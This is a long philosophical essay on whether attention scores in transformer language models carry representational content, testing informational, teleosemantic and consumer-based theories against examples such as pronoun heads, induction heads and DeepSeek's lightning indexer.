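In *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022) recorded brain activity in people reading stories, using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. Attention weights from BERT and GPT-2 predicted responses in much of the frontal and temporal cortex. In a poster on the work, they add that there were six participants, that weights from the middle layers predicted responses best, and that in some areas the weights outperformed the models' own context-sensitive word vectors.

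Later results are less favorable to the weights. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used Lamarre's procedure to build attention features and tested them on brain recordings of 147 people listening to stories. In the auditory cortex, the weights predicted activity less well than measures of how sensitive the model's next-word prediction is to each word. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found the weights on their own only marginally relevant. In models like BERT, supplying word-order information improved predictions from the heads' full outputs much more than predictions from the weights. This suggests that more of the brain-related information lies in what heads move than in where they attend. However, Parra used separate sentences and examined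 heads one by one, while Lamarre's group used whole stories, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

As Rahimi and colleagues describe it, Lamarre's procedure averages each head's attention matrix over a short window of text down to one number per position. These averages may predict brain activity well, but they no longer show which word attended to which.

Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, compared attention weights with eye movements for individual pairs of words. They took a public dataset of the eye movements of 51 people reading science articles, and counted how often the eyes jumped back from each word to each earlier one. That gave 7,388 pairs of words, each with a count and a weight from every head. Before fitting, they removed attention patterns that all the models share, such as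 attending to the first word or the previous one. Weights from the larger LLaMA models predicted the backward jumps better than weights from smaller models, while training a model to follow instructions made no difference. Larger models may do better partly because they supply more predictors, since a layer of the largest model has 64 heads and a layer of the smallest has 12. Testing on new sentences reduces the effect of extra predictors but doesn't remove it.

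The field has had to become more careful about baselines. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, re-examined three popular datasets, including the one Parra's recordings came from. Position in the text, the rate at which words arrive and, for one dataset, word vectors that ignore context accounted for over 80% of the variation in brain activity that a large GPT-2 explained. They tested the model's hidden states, not its attention weights, but many heads attend largely by position, so the same concern applies to attention at least as strongly.

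Even a flawless result of this kind would not settle what a score represents. If attention weights predict blood oxygen in a reader's temporal lobe, then on the probability-raising definition they carry information about it, though nobody thinks they represent it. Presumably the weights and the blood oxygen both depend on something in the text, and the correlation does not identify what that is.

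### No more than the two vectors

A head computes each score from two vectors, and no calculation can put in information that its inputs lack. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ as the residual streams at the two positions, and the positions themselves given,

$$I(F;\,s_{ij}) \;\le\; I(F;\,x_i, x_j)$$

for any fact $F$ about the text. The streams usually carry far more. *Derivational Probing* (2025) recalls a 2019 finding by Hewitt and Manning, who transformed BERT's hidden states so that the distances between words matched their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. One could thus recover whole trees from the vectors, while a syntactic head typically tracks one relation. It can seem, then, that the vectors do the representing and the score is a by-product.

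The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because representations routinely discard information. The needle of a fuel gauge carries no more information about the tank than the current in the wire behind it, but it can still represent the fuel level.

A score can also carry information that neither vector carries alone. Suppose a head's query is 1 for a singular word and −1 for a plural one, its key follows the same rule, and all four combinations are equally common. Their product is 1 when the two words agree in number and −1 when they don't. The product therefore carries all the information about agreement, which is one bit, while the query and key each carry none on their own. Together the two vectors hold two bits, one for the number of each word. The product loses one of these bits because it doesn't distinguish two singular words from two plural ones.

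Real heads are rarely this simple. By a middle layer, the residual stream at a verb has usually picked up information from earlier words, so a score there may repeat information already in the stream. This repetition is not a problem for an informational theory, but it matters a great deal to whether the model needs the score. When Timkey and Linzen forced their four heads to attend to the wrong noun, the model usually still favoured continuations that fit the true subject.

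### The disjunction problem

The crumpled paper that someone takes for a cat raises a more serious problem for informational theories. If the person's state means whatever it correlates with, it should mean "cat, or crumpled paper". Landau and Keren recount that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The name refers to the "or" in the unwanted content.

The problem Fodor raised about minds also applies to attention heads, and the invented table shows how serious it is. The head gave a high weight to 450 words that were not subjects. We can define a property that a word has if it is either the verb's subject or one of those 450 words. Given a high weight, the probability that a word has this property is exactly one, so the property meets Dretske's strict condition, while being the subject does not. Choosing the property with the most mutual information doesn't help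 either, because a contrived property that covers every hit and every error will always have the most. A stricter standard of correlation therefore makes the problem worse.

Less contrived alternative explanations matter more in practice. In "The dog barks", "dog" is the subject of "barks", the word just before it, and a word that often occurs with it. A high score could correlate with any of the three. An experimenter can separate them by using sentences where the subject is not the nearest noun, such as Timkey and Linzen's "The flower by the bed is", or where it does not usually occur with the verb, such as "The bed barks". If a head's high scores still go to the subject in both kinds of sentence, distance and co-occurrence are poor explanations of them.

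This works against any rival that someone has thought of, but it doesn't remove the disjunction, because "the subject in sentences like those tested, and the nearest noun elsewhere" fits the same results. Deleting information from the network doesn't necessarily help either. One common deletion method repeatedly removes the directions that a simple classifier uses to detect a property. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that this method fails to separate the property a researcher has in mind from others that accompany it.

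Dretske tried to solve the problem within informational theory. He proposed in 1981 that only correlations during a learning period fix a state's content, so the state can be in error when something else triggers it later. Critics replied that there is no clear date when a child finishes learning a concept. This objection has less force for a language model, because its training stops at a definite step. But heads also pick wrong words throughout training, so the resulting correlation already includes those errors.

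Fodor's own solution was that a state represents the cause on which its other correlations depend. Crumpled paper triggers the state only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering it, paper would stop too, but cats would still trigger it if paper didn't. An experimenter could run a similar test on an attention head by removing its response to subjects and checking whether its response to misleading nouns also disappears. The test may not identify a single content. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with labelled boxes, the order of the objects and their identity each contributed a separate term to the score. If each term would survive the loss of the other, neither correlation depends on the other, so Fodor's theory doesn't single out either as the content.

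### Vectors, words or things

Even if we knew that a head tracks reference and not distance, we would still have to decide what its scores are about. A score correlates with properties of two vectors, with properties of two words, and sometimes with facts about the people and objects that the words describe. Landau and Keren raise the same question for vision, where a dog triggers a brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina.

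For attention, the data-processing inequality gives an unwelcome answer. A language model has access to the world only through text, so for a fixed head the order is things, words, vectors, score, and

$$I(\text{things};\,s) \;\le\; I(\text{words};\,s) \;\le\; I(\text{vectors};\,s)$$

An attention score always correlates more strongly with things closer to it in the computation, and the closest are the query and key vectors. They meet Dretske's condition that a signal must make what it indicates certain, because a score of exactly 2 guarantees that the query and key are one of the pairs that give 2. If an informational theory held that a score represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, every score would represent its own inputs, and no score could be wrong.

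Dretske answered the corresponding objection about perception by pointing out that a distant thing can produce the same state in many different ways. A white plate looks white at noon and at dusk, although the light that reaches the eye differs. The state therefore carries information about the plate without carrying information about any particular pattern of light. The analogous finding for an attention head would be a score that stays high whether a text continues with "she", "the singer" or "Maria's voice", even though the vectors are quite different. That would be a reason to look beyond the vectors for the score's content, but not a decisive one, because one could still describe the content as a long list of vector pairs, which is the disjunction problem again.

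Whether an attention score can also carry information about things beyond the words depends on the case. The survey of symbolic and distributed approaches describes "duplicate token heads", which attend from a word to an earlier occurrence of the same word. In a story with one John, a high score correlates both with the name being repeated and with the same man being mentioned again. In a story with two Johns, a head that responds only to spelling would attend just as strongly to the wrong man's name. In "Maria sang. She", the score is the same whether the text comes from a newspaper or a novel, so by itself it carries no information about whether Maria exists. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language models represent real-world entities at all or only the grammar and distribution of words.

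Protein models provide the best evidence that attention scores carry information about something distant from the training data. Their attention weights predict which amino acids are in contact in a folded molecule well above the base rate, and laboratories measure these contacts independently of the model. But the weights could instead carry information about evolutionary statistics across families of sequences, which are closer to the training data. Correlation favours this second interpretation, if anything, because the model's information about contacts seems to come through those statistics.

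### What correlation can settle

The informational test is more useful for ruling out possible contents than for identifying the right one. If a head's scores add no information about grammatical subjects once the distance between the words is known, there is little reason to say that they represent subjects, even if a plot of the head's attention looks striking. The syntactic heads and the contact heads pass this test, but several possible contents remain for them.

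Correlation also can't explain how a state could be mistaken. On Dretske's strict definition, information can't be false, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it guarantees that it is so. On the weaker definition, when the invented head puts a high weight on the wrong noun, that weight is one of the 36% of high weights that fall on words other than the subject. It still raises the probability of "subject" from 10% to 64%, as every other high weight does, so it is consistent with the correlation. Calling the weight mistaken requires a reason why it should have fallen on the subject. Landau and Keren follow the teleosemantic tradition and look for that reason in the state's function. For an attention head, the obvious place to look for a function is its training.

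## Does training give attention scores a function that could fix their content?

A weak heart is failing at its function, because evolution preserved hearts for pumping blood. If training similarly preserves attention heads because they perform some function, then a high score on the wrong noun could also be a failure, rather than just a less common result. The obvious difficulty is that training preserves the weight matrices but not the scores, which the model computes anew for each input.

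### What gradient descent keeps

During training, a number called the loss measures how poorly a language model predicted the token that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for each learned number $\theta$ in the model, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss $L$. It then changes the number by a small step, of a size set by $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss:

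$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

The same calculus gives the pressure on a single score. Write $o_i$ for the head's weighted sum of values at position $i$, and $g_i$ for the direction in which a change to that sum would raise the loss fastest. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = w_{ij}\; g_i\cdot(v_j - o_i)$$

Training favours a higher score for a token when moving the head's output towards that token's value would lower the loss. In the "She" example, the values were (1, 0) for "Maria", (0, 1) for "sang" and (1, 1) for the full stop, and the output was (0.76, 0.33). Suppose that a larger first entry in the output would improve the prediction and the second entry makes no difference, so that $g_i$ is (−1, 0). The derivatives are then −0.16 for "Maria", 0.18 for "sang" and −0.02 for the full stop. Training therefore pushes the score of "Maria"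 up and the score of "sang" down. It also pushes the full stop's score up a little, because the first entry of its value is 1. Training favours tokens whose values are useful in this way, whether or not they have anything to do with "She".

These pressures add up over many texts and change $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The way of scoring that survives has lowered the loss overall.

One may doubt that training is selection, because evolution usually works on populations whose members vary and reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts a single set of matrices that does not compete or reproduce. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes the training of an imaginary credit-scoring network, SmartCredit, as a series of small changes, with a check on whether each would have made the error smaller or larger. On that description, every step compares the network with slightly different versions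 of itself and moves towards a better one. Although the other versions exist only in the calculation, the matrices end up as they are because of what they did to the loss, and most teleosemantic theories require roughly that kind of origin.

Only some features of a head get a function in this way. The terms of a score that softmax cancels have no effect on the loss, so they have no function, just as the heart's thumping has none. It is less clear whether a head has a function if the model can now do without it. When Timkey and Linzen misdirected the model's syntactic heads, this usually did little harm to its performance, but those heads may have lowered the loss earlier in training, before other parts of the model learned the same job. Whether they still have a function depends on how recent the selection has to be, and teleosemantic theories differ about that.

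### Selected for what?

Selection by training doesn't by itself determine what the selected states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's internal states can be about the world outside the text if they meet two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of people and documents, and training must have kept the state because carrying that information helped.

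Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and success at it depends only on language. They therefore look for an "ultimate" function whose success depends on the world. Their main candidate comes from fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and training then moves the model towards answers they would rank highly, so states that help the model give true answers survive partly because of how the world is. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to plain prediction in restricted domains such as board games, where a model predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the board. In a 2026 summary, they also allow that the resulting contents may be partly alien and may not match human concepts.

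*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the second condition. It argues that the states of a model trained only on prediction represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe. If most raters thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward the answer "Sydney", and the states that produced it would persist because they matched the raters' beliefs rather than the facts.

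This challenge has less force for relations between tokens than for facts about Australia. The text mostly determines which noun a pronoun refers to, and the model had that text in training, so the head's connection to the fact doesn't have to go through a rater. But the statistical reading is still possible. If a score represents only how often tokens like these go together, then a high score on the wrong noun is correct whenever that noun is the usual one in sentences of that sort, and we again lose the possibility of error that teleosemantics was supposed to provide.

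A decent reply is that training lowers the loss one batch of texts at a time, and when favouring "Maria" helped, it did so because the words that followed were about Maria. The co-occurrence statistics summarise many such occasions but don't explain why favouring "Maria" helped on any one of them. If functions come from whatever explains the successes, finding referents could still be a pronoun head's function, but only if that is how the head succeeded.

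A more radical response is to define functions without appealing to history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, proposes "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function. The philosopher Hurshman has objected that engineers can't intend functions for components they don't understand. The abstract replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming plates.

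On this view, a pronoun head in a model that people use to summarise news has the function of favouring referents if that is how it helps the summaries. The abstract's best argument is that researchers who look inside models mostly want to explain how the models perform now, at the jobs people give them, rather than how they came to be. One drawback is that a head's function changes when its users change. Another is that its content depends on people's intentions, as a fuel gauge's does, which teleosemantic theories set out to avoid. Someone who only wants to predict when a summary will go wrong may not mind these drawbacks.

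The historical and deployment accounts differ on Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, a new model's random starting parameters happen to equal those of a trained model. The two models compute the same scores for every text, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the accidental model's states are not about the world, at least at first, because they have no history. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, since its parameters result from the original's training.) On the deployment account, the accidental model's heads acquire functions as soon as someone starts using the model. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that, on the historical view, no experiment on the two models could reveal which of them has content.

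### A score that has never occurred before

The score between this "She" and this "Maria" came into existence with this text, so nothing can have selected it. The same problem doesn't arise for monkeys' alarm calls, because there are only a few types and each type has its own history. *Teleosemantics* recounts that the monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, which are suitable responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

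Ruth Millikan's treatment of the honeybee dance is more helpful here. A bee that has found food runs in a straight line across the comb while waggling its body. The angle between this run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means that the food is further away. A bee may dance at an angle and for a length of time that no bee has combined before. Evolution selected the mechanisms that produce dances and respond to them, rather than this particular dance, and those mechanisms helped bees because dances matched locations according to a rule. According to Millikan, a new dance derives its function from the function of the mechanisms together with the rule. If the run points 37 degrees to the right of vertical, there should be food 37 degrees to the right of the sun. If there isn't, the dance is false, even if no bee has performed it before.

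An attention score can inherit a function like this only if some rule connects scores with conditions and explains why the matrices lowered the loss. Induction heads come closest to meeting this requirement. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes how they behave. When a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, the head attends from the second A back to B, which helps the model predict that B will come next. The rule is that the score should be high for a token that follows an earlier copy of the current one. This rule determines what the score should be even in a new string, so researchers can test it on repeated random strings that almost certainly never appeared in training.

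The rule need not be about exact copies. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The main feature on the query side was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main feature on the key side was a line break after an "ee" sound. The same rule would cover a rhyme between two words that had never appeared together before.

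Scores may also lack the bee dance's precision. Every change in the dance's angle means a change of direction, so the dance indicates where, not just yes or no. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so any content this precise would have to belong to a difference. The natural candidate is odds. "Maria" scores 1 higher than "sang", so its weight is about 2.7 times as large, which could be read as odds of 2.7 to 1 that "Maria" is the token the head should find.

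There is some mathematical support for this reading. Suppose a head had to output the value vector of the right token and was penalized by the squared distance from it. The expected penalty would be lowest if each weight equaled the probability that its token was the right one. But a language model's loss comes from its final prediction, not from a penalty at each head, so nothing guarantees such weights. An experimenter could test for them by taking pairs in which exactly one token is the right one and the scores differ by 1, and checking whether the higher-scoring token is right about 73% of the time. If the figure were very different, the ranking of the scores might still have a derived function, but the size of the gap between them would not.

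### The wrong noun

In the sentence "Maria phoned Clara because she needed a lift", "she" most naturally means Maria. Suppose a head's function is to favour the noun that a pronoun refers to, but at "she" it gives "Clara" a score of 3 and "Maria" a score of 1, so "Clara" gets 7.4 times the weight. The ranking is false because it puts "Clara" above "Maria". Neither score is false by itself, since adding the same constant to both would leave their relative weights unchanged.

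This falsehood may do no harm. If the text continues with "and her car had broken down", the model needs the information that "she" is one woman in order to predict "her", and it can get this from Clara's value vector as well as from Maria's. The head may also correctly rank "Maria" above "Clara" while the model still predicts badly, because Maria's value vector lacks the information that the next word depends on, or because another head overrides it. Whether a ranking is true is therefore a separate question from whether it is useful, whereas knowing whether a valve's setting helped the engine settles whether the setting was correct.

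But the gradient formula suggests that the function is to favour whichever token's value would lower the loss, not necessarily the referent. On that description, there is no distinction between a false score and an unhelpful one.

The teleosemantic answer is that content comes from what explains success, as the presence of food explains why the frog's snapping helped. Saying that snapping helped because the moment was right for it explains nothing, and neither does saying that a score helped because it favoured a helpful token. If the head lowered the loss in training because it found referents, then reference explains its success and belongs in the content. This seems right, but it assumes that one fact accounts for most of the head's successes. Some of the gains may have come from attending to full stops with useful values. Others may have come from favouring the most recent woman's name,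 which picks out the same token as finding the referent does in every text with only one woman. Only texts like the one about Maria and Clara distinguish finding the referent from finding the most recent woman's name, so it matters whether the head lowered the loss in those. If its function was to find the most recent woman's name, then its preference for "Clara" was correct, and whoever took it for a pronoun head was wrong.

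Luger and colleagues found a similar case in a real head, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The head attends among places, people and teams, which suggested that it linked teams to their players. Yet from "Madrid" it attended to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. That is an error if the head's function is to link teams to players. The researchers then wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. If the head's function is to find the item that doesn't belong, "Messi" was the right answer. The experiments show what the head does on such sentences, but not that training kept it because it does this. The researchers regard the pattern as only part of the head's behaviour.

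The same head shows that a score can look absurd without being false. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. It was responding to features for Zambia that an earlier head had written into the residual stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

If the earlier head had written those features at "a" by mistake, the later head would have produced a false score from bad input while doing exactly what training shaped it to do. A bee is in the same position when it dances accurately for a field that a farmer has just mown. A score can therefore be false without the head that produced it malfunctioning, so finding a malfunction requires checking the streams that went into the score as well as the score itself.

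### One head, three jobs

Teleosemantics has always had trouble with functions that can be described in several ways. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's state represents food or small dark moving things, because selection favoured snapping at both. The best test case for attention is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers first knew for measuring line width. It attends from each line break to the previous one and computes the line's length using character counts from heads in the layer below.

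Luger and colleagues looked at the head's behaviour across ordinary text and found that it does two other things. The model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits long words and years. The head attends from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" back to "1" in "1776". They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. The researchers are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated jobs.

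A head can have several functions, as a tongue both tastes food and shapes speech, without the content of its scores being indeterminate. The receiving token shows which function the head is performing, so a high score from a line break would concern lines and a high score from "776" would concern a number. All three behaviours might also serve a single function, since each links a token to the start of the line, word or year that it ends. The separate clusters count against this, because a head with one general rule would be less likely to have its queries and keys so far apart.

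The years are a harder problem. The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. The researchers found this cutoff by putting one year after another into a fixed prompt. Individual examples had suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999 alike, because a feature for the token "1" interacted with a feature for the three digits that follow.

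The head's low score for 1990 is a mistake if the head's function is to join the parts of split years, but not if its function is to join the parts of years up to 1986. The head's successes fit both descriptions, because they all involve years that both cover.

A defender of teleosemantics can appeal to explanation again. Joining "1" and "776" presumably helps because it identifies the year for the model, and it doesn't matter that 1776 came before 1987. On this view, the simpler rule explains the successes and covers 1990, as the bees' rule covers a new dance, so the low score for 1990 is false. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about why joining helps. Recent years are common in text, and another part of the model may have learned to handle them. A higher score for 1990 would then have brought no benefit, and the cut-off might be part of a sensible division of labour.

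Saved copies of the model from different points in training could help decide between these histories. The gradient formula would show, for years after 1986, whether a higher score on "1" would have lowered the loss. If it would have for long stretches of training, the head was failing to do something that training favored. If training put almost no pressure on the score, the case for a mistake is weak. Even strong pressure would show only that a higher score would have helped, so the defender would still need the appeal to explanation to argue that the actual score was false as well as unhelpful.

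Another head in the same model has the opposite problem. It helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, and the features that drive it differ between kinds of text. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it does one very general job, finding whatever content the model has marked as relevant when the model is about to repeat it. They couldn't state this job precisely enough to check it against every example. Until someone can, nobody can say which of the head's scores are false, even if training has given them a function.

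### A score with a written target

In one part of some recent models, the engineers wrote down what the scores should match. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a language model that, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, picks out a limited number of earlier tokens for its main heads to score. The component that does the picking, the lightning indexer, computes an index score for each earlier token:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w^I_{t,j}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

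Here $t$ is the receiving token, $s$ is an earlier token, and $j$ runs over the indexer's small heads. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $w^I_{t,j}$ sets how much head $j$ counts. The 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores go on to the main heads, so an index score is not an attention score. The two are closely related, though, because an index score also comes from a query and a key and belongs to a pair of tokens.

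DeepSeek started from a model with ordinary attention and froze everything except the new indexer. For each receiving token, the company added up the attention weights of all the main heads and rescaled the result so that it summed to one. This distribution, $p_t$, was the target. The indexer's loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they come apart:

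$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

If the heads together give three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the indexer's scores after softmax are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.21. This warm-up took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then switched the selection on and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The indexer was still trained only to match the main heads, and the main model was trained only to predict the next token.

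This history is far more definite than the pronoun head's, and it distinguishes error from unhelpfulness without any argument about explanation. Suppose the main heads attend mostly to "Clara" where "she" means Maria. An indexer that scores "Maria" highest has missed its target, even if its choice would have improved the prediction. But the definite target also limits the content. An index score represents at most how much the main heads, taken together, attend to a token, and it isn't about pronouns or Maria. An indexer that matches the heads is therefore correct even when they attend to the wrong name. The case also doesn't help to choose between historical functions and deployment functions, because the training and the engineers' intentions give the indexer the same function.

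The standard is less straightforward in the second stage of training, when selection is switched on, because the loss then compares the two distributions only over the tokens that the indexer has selected. If the indexer leaves out a token that the main heads would have attended to, the loss does not correct the omission. Only the short warm-up could therefore make such an omission an error.

Later DeepSeek models have changed the indexer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the layers that use it first compress the keys and values into one entry for every four tokens. The indexer scores these entries, so its scores no longer belong to pairs of single tokens. Training still included a long period of ordinary attention, followed by a short warm-up for the indexer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) drops the ordinary attention and trains with selection from the start. If its indexer also learns by matching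 the main heads, it can match them only on what it has already selected, and no earlier stage provides a standard for what it leaves out. Some of the model's layers compute no index scores and reuse an earlier layer's selection.

Other papers also train an indexer by explicit matching. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the matching loss changes only the indexer's query and key matrices, so training can't make the match easier by moving the main heads towards the indexer. *LatentIndex* (October 2026) trains an indexer to match each layer's average attention. It compares this with IndexCache, in which one indexer serves three layers and learns from the attention of all three. Where the layers differ, no set of scores can match them all. The scores with the lowest loss are those that match the average, even though they would be inaccurate about every one of the layers.

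Even the simplest indexer is trained to match a whole distribution, but the model uses only the ranking of its scores to select tokens. If the heads give three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the indexer gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the indexer has missed its target, but the model selects the same tokens. The indexer's scores are slightly false if their content comes from the training target, but contain no error if it comes from what successful selection requires.

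## What in the model uses an attention score?

An indexer's scores have an obvious user, the step that keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. An ordinary attention score has several possible users. Softmax and the weighted sum use it first, the output matrix and later layers process the result, and the model as a whole makes a prediction. Consumer-based theories tie a state's content to what its consumer needs to succeed, so applying one requires choosing among these users.

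### What a consumer has to be

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, assumes that the call leads straight to running, without the chicks first forming a belief about food and then deciding to eat. The call can still be true or false, because running to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food where she is. (The call also has a directive content, roughly an instruction to come and eat.)

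So a consumer can be very simple, but not everything that reacts to a state is a consumer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan also requires that natural selection or learning has designed the producer and the consumer to cooperate. Hens that call and chicks that come meet this requirement, since neither habit would do much good without the other.

Consumers are harder to find inside a brain. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that behaviour usually depends on many internal states, and that often no single subsystem takes them all in and produces the behaviour. Treating each stage of processing as the consumer of the stage before it raises another problem. The consumer's output is often another representation, and it is unclear how to define the consumer's success without already knowing what that output means. A transformer raises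 both difficulties, because every later layer can read what a head adds to the residual stream, and what the head adds is itself a vector whose content is in question.

Shea's account therefore does not appeal to consumers. On his account, a system can exploit both correlations and structural correspondences, like the one between a map and a city, but a relation fixes content only if it directly helps to explain the system's performance. Suppose a head's high scores correlate both with the noun that a pronoun refers to and with the most recent woman's name. If the second correlation helps prediction only because the pronoun usually refers to the most recent name, the first is the better candidate for the source of content.

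Landau and Keren say that Shea emphasizes downstream consumers, and conclude that we need to trace a language model's mechanisms to find out what it represents. They misdescribe Shea, who counts it as an advantage of his theory that consumers don't determine content. Their conclusion still holds, because showing that a model exploits a relation also requires tracing how its internal state contributes to the task.

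### Senders and receivers

Sender–receiver models make the idea of cooperation precise. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) traces them to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 started from simple codes such as Paul Revere's lanterns, one if by land and two if by sea. Brian Skyrms later gave Lewis's model an evolutionary form. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes a version in which the sender can see the world but can only produce signals, while the receiver can act but sees only the signals. The sender follows a rule that maps states of the world to signals, and the receiver follows one that maps signals to acts. Choice, learning or evolution adjusts the rules according to their payoffs, and the system is at equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone.

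For Skyrms, a signal's content is all the changes it makes to the probabilities of states of the world. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, objects that this account, like other informational theories, has trouble allowing for misrepresentation. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep a version of Skyrms's notion as "informational content" and add "functional content". A signal has functional content only if some selection process maintains the equilibrium and the receiver responds to it differently from at least one other signal. Its functional content is the set of states in which acting on the signal gives a better outcome than ignoring signals altogether.

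When both sides get the same payoffs and the receiver has one response to the signal $M$, the share of state $S_k$ in its functional content is

$$F_k = \frac{P(S_k \mid M)\,\max(0,\,g_k)}{\sum_l P(S_l \mid M)\,\max(0,\,g_l)}$$

where $g_k$ is the payoff in that state minus the average payoff of the receiver's best strategy without signals. In one of their examples there are three equally likely states but only two signals, and the sender uses the same signal for the first two states. The receiver's response pays 7 in the first state and 4 in the second, and the best it could do without signals is also 4 on average. The first state therefore gets the whole content, even though the second state is just as likely when the sender gives the signal.

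By this definition, the signal should be false whenever the second state occurs, yet Shea and colleagues identify false content only in a later example, in which low-quality males sometimes give the signal of a high-quality male to deceive females. The earlier example is the better model for a neural network because training adjusts all the network's parts to reduce the same loss, so their objectives don't conflict.

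Suppose that when a head ranks "Maria" above "Clara", "she" means Maria 80% of the time and Clara 20% of the time. If the rest of the model gains from the ranking only when "she" means Maria, the ranking's functional content is that "she" means Maria, and it is false in the other 20% of cases. If the model also gains half as much in those other cases, perhaps because the value vectors of both names help it to predict "her", then 89% of the total gain comes from the Maria cases and 11% from the Clara cases. The content is then that "she" means Maria or Clara, and the ranking is never false. The content changes because the gains change, even though the ranking's correlation with what "she" means stays the same.

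### Three candidates inside a transformer

None of these philosophers discusses attention heads, but a head has three candidates for the role of consumer. The first is the step that multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. It uses every weight, but training never changes it, and it is the same arithmetic in every head of every standard transformer. In the sender–receiver model's terms, it has no rule of its own to adjust. It is disqualified because it would be exactly the same if the scores had never been accurate about anything. Its simplicity alone would not rule it out, since the chicks' response is simple too.

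Engineers have kept the weighted sum because it works well, and a defender could reply that this is a kind of selection. But the function it gives the weighted sum is extremely general: to mix vectors in whatever proportions it receives. Shea raises a similar worry about general-purpose learning in the brain. A mechanism that finds patterns in sound can learn a loon's song, but its general function doesn't settle whether the resulting state represents loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Likewise, the general function of a weighted sum doesn't settle whether a score concerns reference, recency or anything else.

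The second candidate is the output matrix together with the later layers. Training does shape these parts along with the query and key matrices, so they can come to rely on a head's scores. However, they receive only the mixture of value vectors, and different attention weights can produce the same mixture.

The third candidate is the whole model. Its success is easy to define, because the training loss measures it. But the whole model contains the QK circuit, so the producer of the score would be part of its own consumer. The model also responds to many scores at once, while Millikan's theory requires a response specific to the state in question.

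It is also unclear which of the model's predictions should count. *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity* (2025) reports an experiment in which several models skipped a block of score computations in the middle of a text. Skipping the block in half of the layers significantly raised perplexity (which is lower the better a model predicts the text) for tokens 1,024 to 1,152, but raised it by only 0.01 to 0.02 for tokens 1,920 to 2,048. When the models skipped the block in every layer, the later predictions also got noticeably worse. Many scores may therefore matter only for the next hundred or so predictions, even when the scores themselves are far from negligible.

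A better consumer combines parts of the first two candidates. It consists of the value matrix, the weighted sum, the output matrix and the later layers that depend on them. This unit takes in all the attention weights, and training has adjusted it together with the query and key matrices. The weighted sum is fixed arithmetic, but a consumer can have fixed parts, since much of a chick's leg anatomy is fixed too. If two sets of attention weights give the same mixture, the unit responds to both in the same way, so a consumer-based theory would give them the same content. The content is therefore coarser than the numbers, which is normal for representations, just as a fuel gauge's needle can move slightly without changing what it represents.

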